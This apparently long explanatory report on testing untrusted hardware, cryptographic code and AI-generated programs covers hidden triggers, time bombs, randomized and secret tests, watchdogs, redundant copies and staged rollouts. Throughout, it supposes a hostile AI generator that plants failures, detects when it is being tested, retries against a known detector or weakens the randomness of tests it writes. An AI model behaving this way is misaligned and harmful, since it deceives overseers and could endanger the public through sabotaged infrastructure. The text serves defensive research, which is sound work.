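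The FANCI contest is some evidence on the other side, because some teams designed rare triggers to evade the tool and failed, and evasion succeeded only with DeTrust. Searchers can also use better AI, such as the agent that built the detector for Lazarus edits. Testers may well keep up with designers of similar ability, at least when both sides know the same tricks.

However, a designer who has a copy of the detector can keep trying until a design passes. If the detector catches 97% of infected designs, as the graph-based one did, and each attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting through, the designer would need about 33 attempts on average. The testers would see only the last one. Producing 33 chip designs would take a human team years, but an AI system that can produce and check a design in an hour could finish in a day and a half.

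## Secret and randomized tests before acceptance

A designer who knows exactly how people will test an artifact can run the same tests in private and deliver only a version that passes. Testers can take away this advantage by keeping part of the test secret, or by choosing part of it at random after the designer has handed the artifact over.

### Tests that the designer knows

Many chips test themselves when they power on. A small circuit on the chip feeds a fixed series of patterns to the circuit under test. Storing the right answer to every pattern would take too much memory, so the chip condenses all the answers into one short number, the *signature*, and compares it with the signature of a defect-free chip. A signature usually has 32 bits, so a defective chip has about one chance in four billion of producing the right one by luck.

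A chip's built-in self-test (BIST) is good enough for accidental defects. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) explains how a dishonest factory can beat it, using an attack that Becker and colleagues had published. The target is a circuit that makes 128-bit random numbers by encrypting a 128-bit seed with a 128-bit key. The factory fixes the whole key and 96 bits of the seed, leaving only 32 bits that vary, so someone who knows the fixed values can find any output within about four billion guesses. The numbers still pass statistical tests for randomness, because good encryption produces random-looking output even when its input hardly varies.

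Most choices of constants would give the wrong signature, but the factory knows the patterns, so it can simulate one choice after another until it finds one that gives the right signature. Dubrova and colleagues expect this to take about two billion simulations on average. If the attempts are independent, the average is closer to four billion. At 10,000 simulations a second, either number would take less than five days.

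They also give an example that can be checked by hand, with a four-bit signature and eight test patterns. A working circuit ends with the signature 0101. If one of the circuit's four memory elements is stuck at zero, the signature is wrong after each of the first seven patterns but is 0101 after the eighth. The chip therefore passes, even though its random numbers are half as hard to guess.

A designer can also exploit the inputs that tests leave out. Testers need only three of the four possible input combinations to check a two-input AND gate for ordinary manufacturing defects, because applying zeros to both wires reveals no additional defects. In an example from Electronic Design's *Simulation for strategic hardware Trojans testing*, the attacker knows how engineers generate such tests and builds a trigger that only the omitted combination sets off.

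Dubrova and colleagues propose two ways to withhold the test patterns until the factory has finished the chip. In the first, the buyer or a trusted third party programs a key into the finished chip. The key determines where the patterns start, and therefore which signature is correct. In the second, a central computer sends the chip different patterns for every test and checks the signature itself. This requires more communication, but varying the patterns also helps catch more accidental faults.

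The key doesn't have to stay secret after the chip is made, because the factory can no longer change the circuits. If somebody reads the key while the chip is away for repair, the owner can program a new key.

Both methods calculate the right signature by simulating the chip, so they need a sound description of it. In the first method, the chip also does its own pass/fail check, so a factory willing to alter more of the chip could presumably make it always report success.

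### Stopping at a random point

New test patterns don't help against a time bomb, because its designer only needs to know when testing will end. Testers can also randomize when testing ends.

Suppose testers will run a part at most a million times, and its owner will then use it 1,000 times before retiring it. The testers choose the number of tests at random, from one to a million, after the designer has delivered the part. The designer has set a counter to make it fail on its 500,000th run. If the testers run 500,000 tests or more, they see the failure. If they run fewer than 499,000, the owner retires the part before its 500,000th run. The part fails in service only if the number of tests is between 499,000 and 499,999, which has a probability of 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%.

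The same reasoning applies to any setting of the counter. With up to T tests followed by n uses, the failure occurs in service for at most n of the T possible test lengths, so the chance of this is at most n/T. This limit holds even if the designer knows T and the whole procedure.

This guarantee covers only the first n uses. A part set to fail on run T + 1 passes every possible test and is certain to fail if the owner keeps using it long enough. The guarantee also requires that the part have no other way to detect that testing has ended. If the water company wanted the same 0.1% limit for a million decisions by its pump program, it would need up to a billion tests. At a thousand a second, these would take up to eleven and a half days, but the program could detect from that pace that it was not in service unless the engineers also sped up every clock it could read.

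### Hiding the inputs

Stopping the tests at a random point doesn't protect against a cheat code, because the testers may never enter the code, no matter when they stop. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) presents a defence against both kinds of trigger, in which a chip is built from many untrusted parts and one small trusted circuit, the *master*.

The master uses *secret sharing* to split each input into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, so no part receives a whole input. For example, to split a number v, it can pick a random number r and send r to one part and v − r to another, with the numbers wrapping round at some limit. Each part then receives a number that is equally likely to be any value in the range, whatever v is. If one particular 64-bit input triggers a part, an attacker can't get that input to the part by supplying it to the chip.

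The parts work in groups of three and compute the answer from their shares. For addition, each part just adds the shares it holds. Multiplication requires the parts to exchange disguised intermediate results through the master. At the end, the master combines the shares of the answer.

Sharing also means that the parts receive random-looking numbers both in trials and in service, so their inputs don't reveal whether they are being tested. A trigger common enough to occur among those numbers would probably fire during the trials.

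To counter the remaining threat, time bombs, the testers choose a separate random test length for each group. Several groups then process every input, and the master outputs the majority answer. The master's output can be wrong only if at least half of the groups fail during service. Suppose there are five groups, each with a 0.1% chance of failing. There are ten ways to choose three groups out of five, so the chance that three or more fail is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in a hundred million.

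If n is below T/2, each group is more likely than not to work throughout its service, and with enough groups the majority is almost certainly right. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the scheme as guaranteeing fewer than T/2 correct outputs, after which the device stops. A random test length between one and T averages about T/2, so on average the testers must run each part more times in testing than it will run in service.

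Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built part of such a device in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (2018). They used ordinary programmable chips to put one group of three parts and a master on a circuit board that cost 120 US dollars. It encrypted about 2.3 million bits a second with AES, a standard encryption method. The paper's exact probabilities deserve some caution because it predates a 2020 correction by Dziembowski and colleagues, who had made an error in the statement of their first theorem.

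From this they estimated what a complete device with faster connections could do:

| Longest test | Data encrypted afterwards | Groups | Size of the master, in gates | Chance of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 bits | 5 | 152 | 2⁻⁹² |
| 1 day | 1 million bits | 7 | 198 | 2⁻⁸² |
| 1 day | 1 billion bits | 17 | 430 | 2⁻⁸⁷ |
| 7 days | 1 billion bits | 13 | 337 | 2⁻⁸⁹ |

Even the largest of these chances is tiny. But a billion bits is only 125 megabytes, which the device in the last row would encrypt in about half a minute, after its owner had spent up to a week testing it. Bronchain and colleagues put the cost at 640 dollars, about the price of the 40 chips alone.

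The trusted master circuit needs a few hundred gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES circuit, so people have far less to inspect. It stays about the same size even if the untrusted parts do something more complicated. The guarantee holds even if one dishonest manufacturer makes all the untrusted parts, but it doesn't cover triggers that arrive outside the normal inputs, such as a radio signal.

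However, the scheme protects against a dishonest factory only if the design is honest, because the testers check every part against a specification they trust. If a hostile generator wrote the specification and put a cheat code in it, the parts would correctly compute the harmful answer from their shares, even though no part would receive the code itself.

Testers may not need randomness if they can limit what the factory can change. *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* (Gałązka, 2024) describes circuits for which a small, fixed set of tests gives a guarantee for unlimited use. It assumes that an attacker who tampers with the circuit has to keep its original layout, which rules out adding a counter. The testable version of a circuit is up to about 20 times as large as the original. A buyer would still have to make sure that the factory kept to the layout, and the scheme doesn't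 protect against a cheat code in the original design.

### Programs that can correct their own answers

For some calculations, testers can hide the input without splitting up the program. The method for adding numbers that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe comes from a line of work that began with *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994).

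Suppose a program P is supposed to compute f(x) = ax mod p, which means multiplying x by a fixed number a and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. It gives the wrong answer for 1% of inputs, and x might be one of them. The user picks a random r between 0 and p − 1 and computes

P(x + r) − P(r)

with all the arithmetic done modulo p. If both answers are right, the result is a(x + r) − ar = ax. With a = 7 and p = 101, for example, the right answer for x = 20 is 39. If r is 90, then x + r is 110, which becomes 9. The program should return 63 for 9 and 24 for 90, and 63 − 24 is 39.

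r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range, so each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The corrected answer is wrong at most 2% of the time for every x, including one that the designer chose as a cheat code. If the user repeats this with five independent values of r and takes the majority answer, the result can be wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong, which happens at most about 8 times in 100,000.

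The user must know that the program is right on most inputs, and the same structure makes it possible to test this. Testers pick random x and y and check whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y). If the two are nearly always equal, the program agrees with multiplication by some fixed number on nearly all inputs. To confirm that the number is a, testers check that P(r + 1) − P(r) equals a for random values of r. These checks use only addition, subtraction and comparison, so testers don't need a trusted program that can multiply. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), which summarizes the original work, explains that users can choose how small a chance of error they want, and that both the test and the correction remain efficient.

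A program with a memory can defeat this. If it sees x + r and then r, it can subtract r to recover x. It could also contain a time bomb. Users would have to clear its memory between questions, or ask two copies that can't communicate.

Most designs lack this structure, in which the right answer for x follows from the answers to other questions that look random. Polynomials also have it, but the number of questions grows with the degree. For a quadratic, the user needs three answers, so an error rate of 1% becomes at most 3%. For a polynomial of degree 50, the user needs 51 answers, and the corrected answer could be wrong 51% of the time, which is too often for a majority vote to help. Complexity theorists have shown that a large class of hard problems, including many in scheduling, can't have this structure in its simplest form unless a widely held conjecture is false.

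The pump program certainly doesn't have this property. Knowing how to set the valves for two random pairs of pressure readings tells the engineers very little about how to set them for a third. Many random pairs would also be physically impossible in a water main, so a program could recognize them as tests.

### Watchdogs for cryptographic code

Cryptographic programs have unusually exact specifications, and researchers have studied how to test them when a hostile supplier wrote the code. *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs* (Bemmann, Chen and Jager) cites news reports that a spy agency subverted a widely used implementation of Dual EC, a random-number generator, and that another government then exploited it too.

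In this work, a *watchdog* is a tester that compares the supplied code with its specification. An offline watchdog tests the code once, before anyone uses it. An online watchdog also monitors messages during use, which can reveal more but is much harder to arrange.

Even an offline watchdog may need a huge number of tests if the code fails rarely. Bemmann, Chen and Jager get round this by changing how people use the code. In the simplest version of their method, the user runs the suspect code 128 times, with fresh random numbers, to produce 128 secret keys. A small trusted operation combines these into one key, which is secure if at least one of the 128 is. The argument has two cases:

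- If the code goes wrong for at least half of all random numbers, 128 tests will miss this with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸.
- If it goes wrong for fewer than half, the chance that all 128 keys are bad is below 2⁻¹²⁸.

In both cases, 128 tests are enough. The watchdog doesn't need to catch rare failures, because they can't spoil all the keys. The user's public keys and encrypted messages get much longer, though extra testing can limit the increase. By the same reasoning, 32 keys would be enough with about 1,400 tests.

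Cheat codes, specific inputs that make a program misbehave, need a different remedy. For example, an encryption program could send one particular message unencrypted, and no practical number of tests would reveal it. Bemmann and colleagues address this by having the suspect code produce only the key, without seeing the message. A trusted operation then combines the key with the message.

Digital signatures are harder because the code has to handle something that depends on the message. In *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite*, Chow, Russell and colleagues (2019) first considered signing two random-looking messages in place of the real one. The user picks a random u and asks for signatures on u and on u combined with the message m, so the signing code never receives m itself. Without further safeguards, forgers could combine pieces of two genuine signatures into a valid signature on a new message.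 Chow and colleagues prevented this by labelling the first and second pieces differently and putting the same random tag on both.

The second scheme also has to guard against a supplier who wrote the signature-checking code, because that code could accept one special signature for every message. The scheme therefore makes the code calculate a long number instead of answering yes or no, and a trusted comparison checks the number against the right value. The number is much harder for a rigged program to guess than a "yes" is to output.

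The supplier might still prepare for this by working out some of the right values in advance and hiding triggers for them in the code. Chow and colleagues therefore include a random number that someone generates only after the supplier has delivered everything, as with the key in the self-testing chips. The number can be public. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles*, by Bemmann, Berndt and Chen, uses the same order of events to build a scheme that needs fewer idealized assumptions, although its signatures are longer and take more computation.

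All these schemes require a trusted way to assemble the tested components. Both papers by Bemmann and co-authors acknowledge that offline watchdogs can't protect against time bombs. An AI-made pump program also has no exact specification for a watchdog to compare it with.

### How testers lose the advantage

A fixed artifact can't use anything its designer learns after delivery. If the water company's test plan leaks a week after the program arrives, the results for that program are still valid, but the designer could use the plan to build the next one. Ofria's organisms learned to recognize the test inputs because he kept using the same ones, and a generator that produces successive versions could learn to recognize them much faster.

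A generator can also learn what a secret test measures from the testers' verdicts, even if nobody leaks the test. In the earlier example, where the engineers measure 15 of 20 kinds of hidden harm, a generator that picks a kind at random passes only 25% of the time. But if the company returns each rejected program and asks for another, the generator can rule out that kind and try a different one. It then needs three and a half attempts on average to find an unmeasured kind.

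Choosing a new secret list of 15 for every attempt hardly helps. Each attempt then has a 25% chance of success, and the average number of attempts needed to succeed rises only to four. The company would gain more by limiting the number of attempts and by treating a failure that looks planted as a reason to stop using the generator. It could also report that a program had failed without saying why, but that would make it harder for an honest generator to fix accidental faults.

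A generator may not need feedback if it can predict the tests from engineering standards and textbooks. Random tests are harder to predict, but only within the range the testers draw them from. If the testers randomize the pressure readings but always leave the temperature at 15 °C, a generator could predict that a failure triggered at −10 °C would probably not occur during the tests.

A generator with access to the company's network could also look for the test plan. The company can keep the plan on a separate network, but it may be more reliable to choose tests at random after the program arrives, so that there is no complete plan to steal beforehand.

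Secret and randomized tests can't be relied on if the generator helped to write them. Programmers increasingly ask AI systems to produce code and its tests together, which is convenient and often improves both. But a hostile generator could leave its trigger out of the tests or record a harmful output as the expected one. It could also weaken the randomness in a way that looks like ordinary carelessness.

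For example, software usually calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, the *seed*. If the test program takes its seed from the date, only about 3,650 test runs are possible in the next ten years, and the generator can simulate them all beforehand. If each run tries 10,000 combinations of readings from three gauges with a thousand values each, all the runs together cover less than 4% of the billion combinations. The generator can choose its trigger from the rest, and the pump program will pass on whatever day the engineers test it.

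The engineers can prevent this by taking the seed from dice or a physical source of randomness after the program arrives. They also have to check that the test program uses that seed. Checking this is a much smaller job than understanding forty thousand lines of pump code, but they can't give the job to the same generator.

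## Tests and safeguards after acceptance

The engineers can keep checking the pump program once it controls a real water main. It can no longer behave well in the trial and badly in service, because they are now checking the decisions that move the valves. However, the first failure they see may be a burst main.

A lot therefore depends on whether a check comes before or after a decision takes effect. A separate device that examines each valve command can block the dangerous ones before they do harm. An engineer who reads the log every morning may discover a bad command only after it has flooded the street.

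Medicine gives some idea of how much trials miss when nobody is trying to defeat them. By the Rule of Three, a drug that causes no liver failure in 3,000 patients could still cause it in one patient in a thousand, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of nearly 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an official safety communication. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

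A drug's side effects usually harm some patients before others, so doctors can learn from the early cases. A hostile designer can try to make every copy of an artifact fail on the same day, which would leave no early cases to learn from.

### Comparing copies

One safeguard is to run two copies of an artifact on the same inputs and stop if their answers differ. This catches a breakdown in one copy, but copies with a planted failure can fail together. For example, if two chips both contain a counter that makes them fail from the 5,000th use, they will give the same wrong answers.

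Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by putting the two copies out of step. Before the chips go into use, testers run only one of them, on a random number of inputs from 0 to T − 1, and check its answers against a trusted version. In service, a small trusted master circuit sends every input to both chips and stops if their answers differ.

Suppose the testers ran the first chip 3,000 times. It then reaches its 5,000th use after 2,000 uses in service, when the other chip has counted only 2,000. The chips' answers differ, and the master stops before it passes on a wrong one. The designer could set the second chip to fail earlier, but would have to guess how many times the first chip had been tested.

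This doesn't protect against cheat codes. Both chips receive the same inputs, so one input too rare to appear in the tests could make both give wrong answers from then on.

The full construction therefore uses twelve copies. Testers run six of them on the same random number of inputs and leave the other six untested. In service:

- Chip 1 always receives the real input and supplies the answer.
- The master tosses a coin to decide whether chip 2 or chip 3 receives the real input too. The other receives a random input.
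- The remaining chips receive a mixture of real and random inputs.
- The master compares chips that received the same input, and stops if any pair disagrees.

If a cheat code reaches chips 1 and 2, both start giving wrong answers, but chip 3 does not. The two sides' outputs differ as soon as the coin pairs chip 1 with chip 3. The chance that this takes more than ten further inputs is about one in a thousand.

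Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a hostile maker will probably be caught or be limited to wrong answers on a share of inputs proportional to 1/T, and that no scheme of this simple kind can do fundamentally better. Suppose the testers run each of the twelve chips a million times. The maker can pick one in 12 million of all possible inputs at random and make every chip give the same wrong answer to those inputs. The chips then have about a 37% chance of passing all 12 million tests, and the master will never detect a disagreement.

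A limit proportional to 1/T can still be high if the constant is large. For the two-chip version, against chips whose only memory is a counter, the formula in the proof gives a limit of about 380,000/T on the share of wrong answers, which the maker has less than a 5% chance of exceeding undetected. With T at a million, that would allow 38% of answers to be wrong. The researchers did not try to make the constants small, so the scheme may work far better, but a buyer can't assume that a million tests limit wrong answers to one in a million.

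The proof also requires that the chip's proper job not depend on earlier inputs and that its inputs be independent of one another. The copies receive different inputs, so even correctly working copies would come to disagree if they relied on earlier inputs. Without independence, rare inputs might arrive in bursts, like the readings during a storm. One could reach chips 1 and 2 and the next could reach chips 1 and 3, so that all three went wrong together. The pump program meets neither condition, because it must remember earlier readings and each reading resembles the last.

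Even a few wrong answers may be too many for a chip that holds a secret key, because it could use them to leak the key. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest combining the outputs of three such devices with separate keys, so that one correct output is enough to hide the secret. If each device is wrong about once in a billion uses, all three should be wrong together about once in a billion billion billion uses, although the researchers have not proved that the scheme works.

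Twelve chips are also expensive. The same team conjectures that two could be enough if the master usually sends each input to only one of them, chosen at random, and occasionally sends it to both and compares the outputs. With T at a million, it would be sensible to compare outputs for about one input in a thousand. The time bombs and cheat codes they considered would then escape detection with a probability of roughly one in a thousand, though this is also unproved.

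Extra copies of software cost much less, but they can usually all read the same clock. If a program is written to fail on 1 March, every copy will fail that day, so comparing the copies won't reveal the fault.

The owner could instead compare two versions from different makers. Waksman describes this for chips, with two implementations of each part from separate supply chains. The duplication roughly doubles the chip's area and power use. A disagreement can show that something is wrong but not which version is at fault, so the owner would need a third version to outvote the bad one. Two pump programs would also often disagree about valve settings even if neither was built to fail.

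### Answers that come with a proof

In *verifiable computation*, an artifact supplies each answer with a short mathematical proof that it is correct. A small trusted checker passes on the answer only if the proof is valid. Chakraborty and colleagues note that this method needs no tests before use, needs only one copy of the artifact, and works for any sequence of inputs. A time bomb or cheat code can still make the artifact produce a wrong answer, but the checker will almost certainly reject it.

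However, the artifact can be designed to withhold a valid proof, perhaps from its first use. A pump program that stopped responding while firefighters were drawing water could do serious harm even if it never gave a wrong answer. The water company would need a fallback, such as the old program, whose behaviour the engineers know. It would need the same fallback if it used copies that stop when they disagree. The designer could still choose when the old program took over, but not what it did next.

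*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) treats *proofs of inference* as a distinct kind of work. Such a proof certifies that an output is what a particular AI model produces for a particular input. This helps a customer who suspects a supplier of secretly running a cheaper model. But if the model contains a planted failure, the proof will still certify the harmful output as genuine.

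A *self-proving model*, an idea from Amit and colleagues, has to prove to a fixed checker that its output is correct, and the check doesn't depend on how the model found the answer. Suppose the task is to find the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. The model answers 6 and supplies the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no larger number can divide both.

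According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the protection against wrong answers has to hold for every possible prover, while the model's ability to prove correct answers is measured across a distribution of inputs. So a hostile generator would have almost no chance of getting a wrong answer accepted, but it could build a model that scores very well on average and still fails to prove its answer on one chosen input. People also have to write the checker by hand, which requires a precise definition of a correct answer, and the water company doesn't have one.

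Proofs of inference for neural networks are slow to produce. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) explains that converting a network into a form suited to these proofs often makes the calculation 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, which is too slow for a chatbot that must reply within a second. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists cutting the delay by orders of magnitude as an open problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) guarantees only that the output comes from a distribution not too far from the correct model's.

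A delay may matter less at a pumping station. If the program makes a decision in a millisecond and the proof takes 10,000 times as long, the answer arrives after ten seconds. That is probably fine for saving electricity overnight, but it could be too slow when a pipe bursts.

### Blocking the trigger or the payload

Owners can also assume that a chip contains a planted failure and try to keep it from being triggered. Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan published methods for this in 2011, and Waksman's thesis develops them further.

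Frequent power cuts can protect a chip from time bombs, hidden circuits that count clock ticks and trigger a failure at a set number. Suppose a chip ran for 10 million ticks in testing without going wrong. If the owner briefly cuts its power after every nine million ticks in service, a counter in memory that is erased when the power goes off never gets as far as it did in the tests. At a billion ticks a second, this requires a reset about every nine milliseconds. Many parts of a chip only turn inputs into outputs and can resume at once. For the others, the system saves the information they need elsewhere and restores it after the reset.

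A hostile designer could try to hide the count in the saved information. Waksman argues that this would make the information incorrect during the tests, and that one honest tester would be enough to catch the error. This seems reasonable for a part whose saved information has a clear specification. But an AI-made pump program might save thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret, and one of them could be a count. Nightly restarts also wouldn't stop the program from reading the date.

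To block cheat codes, the owner can scramble the inputs in a way that still lets the chip do its job. Suppose a part is meant to square numbers, and 12 is its cheat code. A trusted circuit multiplies 12 by a random number, such as 5, and sends the part 60, so the part never receives the 12. The part returns 3,600, and the trusted circuit divides by 25 to get 144. If a part only stores or moves data, the circuit can flip a random selection of the bits on the way in and flip them back on the way out.

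The scrambling depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. Someone working with the designer might supply a series of zeros to a memory unit, which would then receive the random numbers themselves and might then be able to predict later ones. By Waksman's figures, a designer attempting this attack and willing to accept a 10% chance of success would still have to hide a threefold increase in area.

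A cheat code can be a sequence, as in Waksman's example of a memory controller that misbehaves after 50 requests in a particular order. If the owner's circuit shuffles the requests, they could arrive in any of about 3 × 10^64 orders. Where shuffling would change the result, the circuit can insert harmless dummy requests to break up the sequence.

In their 2011 paper, Waksman and Sethumadhavan reported an average slowdown of less than 1%, so these methods add little overhead, at least for chips whose parts have simple and well-understood jobs. They are much harder to apply to the pump program as a whole, because it can't work on scrambled readings or correct its own answers. The company also couldn't shuffle the readings, since the program needs to know whether the pressure is rising or falling.

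A trusted person has to add the protective circuits after the untrusted designers have finished, so that nobody can redesign the chip to get around those circuits. If an AI system designed the whole chip, including its protections, the protections would be no more trustworthy than the rest. The methods also depend on a trustworthy factory and trustworthy design tools.

If a trigger fires anyway, a monitor may catch the payload. Waksman's TrustNet system checks whether the parts of a chip follow simple rules for interacting. For example, the part that decodes instructions should not pass on more instructions than it receives. The monitor needs only a few logic gates, so people can check it thoroughly. It compares reports from neighbouring parts, so it does not help if one hostile designer made all of those parts.

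The water company could similarly enforce its rule about the outlet valves with a simple switch that prevents the last open valve from closing while the pumps are running. Someone other than the generator would have to supply the switch.

### Running one copy ahead

Another safeguard is to keep one copy older than the others. If the failure depends on age or amount of use, this *lead unit* fails first, and the owner can remove or repair the others before they reach the same point. The two-chip scheme above works similarly, but its copies are offset by a random number of uses, and a circuit detects immediately when they behave differently.

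The lead unit has to stay ahead of the others in whatever the failure depends on. Suppose the first pumping station makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a second station gets the program 181 days later but makes 3,000 a day. The second station's total passes the first's about 90 days after the second gets the program. If the program counts decisions, the first station may then no longer give any warning, so the company would do better to start with its busiest station.

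A lead unit can't give early warning of a failure triggered by a date, a news event or a signed message sent to all the copies at once, because every copy meets the trigger at the same moment. The company could set the lead unit's clock a year ahead, but, as on the rig, the program's other inputs could reveal the real date.

### A staged release

Suppose the company has 100 stations. It installs the program at one of them on 1 January 2027, at nine more on 1 July 2027 and at the remaining 90 on 1 January 2028. The table shows four possible planted failures, assuming that the engineers correctly blame the program after the first failure and can remove it before any other copy reaches the same age.

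| Program fails | First failure | Stations hit | Warning for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an age of 300 days | 28 October 2027 | 1 | 181 days for the next nine; the last 90 don't have it yet |
| At an age of 500 days | 15 May 2028 | 1 | 181 days for the next nine, a year for the last 90 |
| On 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 10 | The last 90 don't have it yet |
| On 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 100 | None |

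The staged release works well against both failures that depend on age, even the one that appears after every station has the program. The gap between installation dates protects the other stations. If the company had installed the last 90 copies a week after the first, it would have had a week to find the cause and remove those copies.

A staged release limits the damage from a failure set for a fixed date only if that date comes before the last stage. A designer who can guess roughly when the company will finish the rollout can choose a later date.

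The engineers might also misread the warning and blame the first burst on an old pipe. The nine copies from July would then fail 181 days later. To avoid this, the engineers could treat any serious failure at the lead station as a possible program fault until they had ruled that out, and keep enough records there to do so.

A more careful designer could also write the program to check its installation date and fail at 300 days only if it was installed in 2028. The lead unit would then never fail. Or each copy could use its serial number to set a different age at which to fail. If the 100 failures were spread evenly over two years, the lead unit probably wouldn't be the first to fail, but the failures would come about a week apart, so operators could still save most of the other stations after seeing the first few.

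How much the company can undo depends on the type of harm and on how many stations fail together. Restoring the old program may take a few hours and repairing one main a few days, but the company probably doesn't have the crews or spare pipe to repair 100 mains at once. It can't undo a death in a flooded basement. If the program has leaked an encryption key, the company can replace the key, but an eavesdropper may already have read the old messages.

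The company can restore the old program only if it still has a working copy, equipment that can run it and staff who remember how. These tend to disappear once every station runs the new program. Leaving ten stations on the old program would keep all three, and those ten would still be pumping water on 1 March 2028.

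## Fixed artifacts compared with AI agents that adapt

The water company can keep the old program as a fallback because a stored program doesn't change. A suspect program doesn't change either, so its designer can't respond to what testers do after delivery, but an AI agent that keeps taking in information can.

### What testers can do with something that stays the same

If the engineers have a complete copy of the pump program, they can:

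- copy it again and run a thousand tests at once, without any copy learning what happened to the others
- reset it to an earlier state, which wipes out its record of a test
- repeat the same inputs in another order and see whether the answers change
- test it with methods that nobody had invented when the generator wrote it
- take it apart, by reading the code or by removing pieces and running the rest.

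Later methods can expose what earlier searches missed. Dorschel and colleagues, for example, found the altered cells in images that the Bochum searchers had already examined. If each new method has an independent 5% chance of exposing a planted failure, 20 methods together have about a 64% chance.

The company could instead put an AI agent in charge of the station. The agent would be a language model that reads the gauges, sets the valves, keeps notes and looks things up online. If the company holds the model's weights and the notes, it can copy and reset both. If the agent runs on the supplier's computers, the company can only start a new conversation, and it can't tell what the supplier's system has kept from the old one.

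Even when the company holds the weights, the agent can read about a new test method before the engineers use it. Its copies may be able to leave each other messages online. Changing the order of the questions also reveals less, because even an honest agent should take account of what people have already told it. The engineers can examine the weights and still not know how the agent will react to next year's news.

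At any moment, though, an agent's weights, notes and surrounding software make up a fixed artifact. Engineers can save it and restore the agent to that state as often as they like, but the saved copy can't include information that the agent will receive later.

### Why fixed answers are easier to check

Suppose a program should store a different password for each of 1,000 remote valves, but it stores only 100 and uses each for ten valves. A tester asks for the passwords of 40 random valves. If the program's answers are fixed, the chance that at least two of those passwords match is over 99.9%.

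An adaptive program with the same 100 passwords can answer each question about a new valve with a password it hasn't used yet. If the tester asks about the same valve again, the program looks up its earlier answer and repeats it. It can pass any test of up to 100 valves this way.

If the tester can reset the program before every question, it has no record of which passwords it has given. Its answer can then depend only on the current question, so the shared passwords show up again. (If it picked a password at random each time, the tester could catch it by asking about one valve repeatedly.)

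A tester who can't reset the program can use a second copy that has no contact with the first. The tester asks the first copy about 40 valves, then asks the second about only one of them, chosen at random. If the first copy has given 40 different passwords, the two will disagree at least 16% of the time on average. Twenty rounds, each with new random valves, would reveal a disagreement about 97% of the time. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) compare this kind of check to questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story, but neither knows what the police have asked the other.

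Fixed answers are also the basis of *program checking*, which Blum and Kannan (1989) introduced in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* and developed in a 1995 journal version. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, so they settled for checking one answer at a time. The checker is a small program that may also run the suspect program on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

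- If the suspect program is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer at least two-thirds of the time.
- If the answer in question is wrong, the checker accepts it less than one-third of the time.

Repeating the check makes both kinds of error as rare as the user wants, but it doesn't show that the program is right on any other input.

Arora and Barak give an example that can be restated with maps of water pipes. A program reports that two maps with differently numbered junctions show different networks. To test this, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one map, renumbers its junctions at random, and asks the program whether the result matches the first map. If the networks are different, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, the renumbered map reveals nothing about the coin toss, so the program has about one chance in a million of passing 20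 rounds.

This check also works against an adaptive program, because remembering earlier questions doesn't help it guess the next toss. Theorists call such an exchange an *interactive proof* and call the party in the program's position the *prover*. The prover is assumed to have unlimited computing power and can base each answer on the earlier questions.

Some checks work only when the answers are fixed. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* shows that program checkers exist for the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as working out who wins from a given position in a version of chess on boards of any size. An efficient checker can verify such answers from two provers that can't communicate, but not from a single adaptive prover, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different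 turn out to be the same. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) studied adaptive programs in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*.

The pump program has no such checker, because nobody has defined the right answer for every set of readings. But its engineers can still use resets and isolated copies.

### What a reset exposes

Hodges and Stebila (2021), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, studied how to detect malicious cryptographic programs by resetting them. These programs leak a secret key through output that looks normal. Many of them keep a *state*, stored information that changes as they run. The tester can't read the state but can return the program to any earlier state. In practice, testers can do this by cloning a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer.

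Testers can expose three published designs by resetting them. One is a malicious program that signs messages. The signature schemes it attacks use fresh random numbers, so an honest program that signs the same message twice will almost always produce two different signatures. The malicious program takes its "random" numbers from a stored sequence, so if the tester resets it and has it sign the same message again, the signature is identical.

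Another malicious signing program passes that test. It makes an honest signature first and uses it to compute the numbers for the next one, so after a restart it makes a new honest signature. To detect it, the tester has to save the program's state after the first signature, make a second, restore the saved state and make the second again. The program produces the same second signature both times. Three signatures and one reset are enough, and the same procedure exposes a malicious program for agreeing on a shared key.

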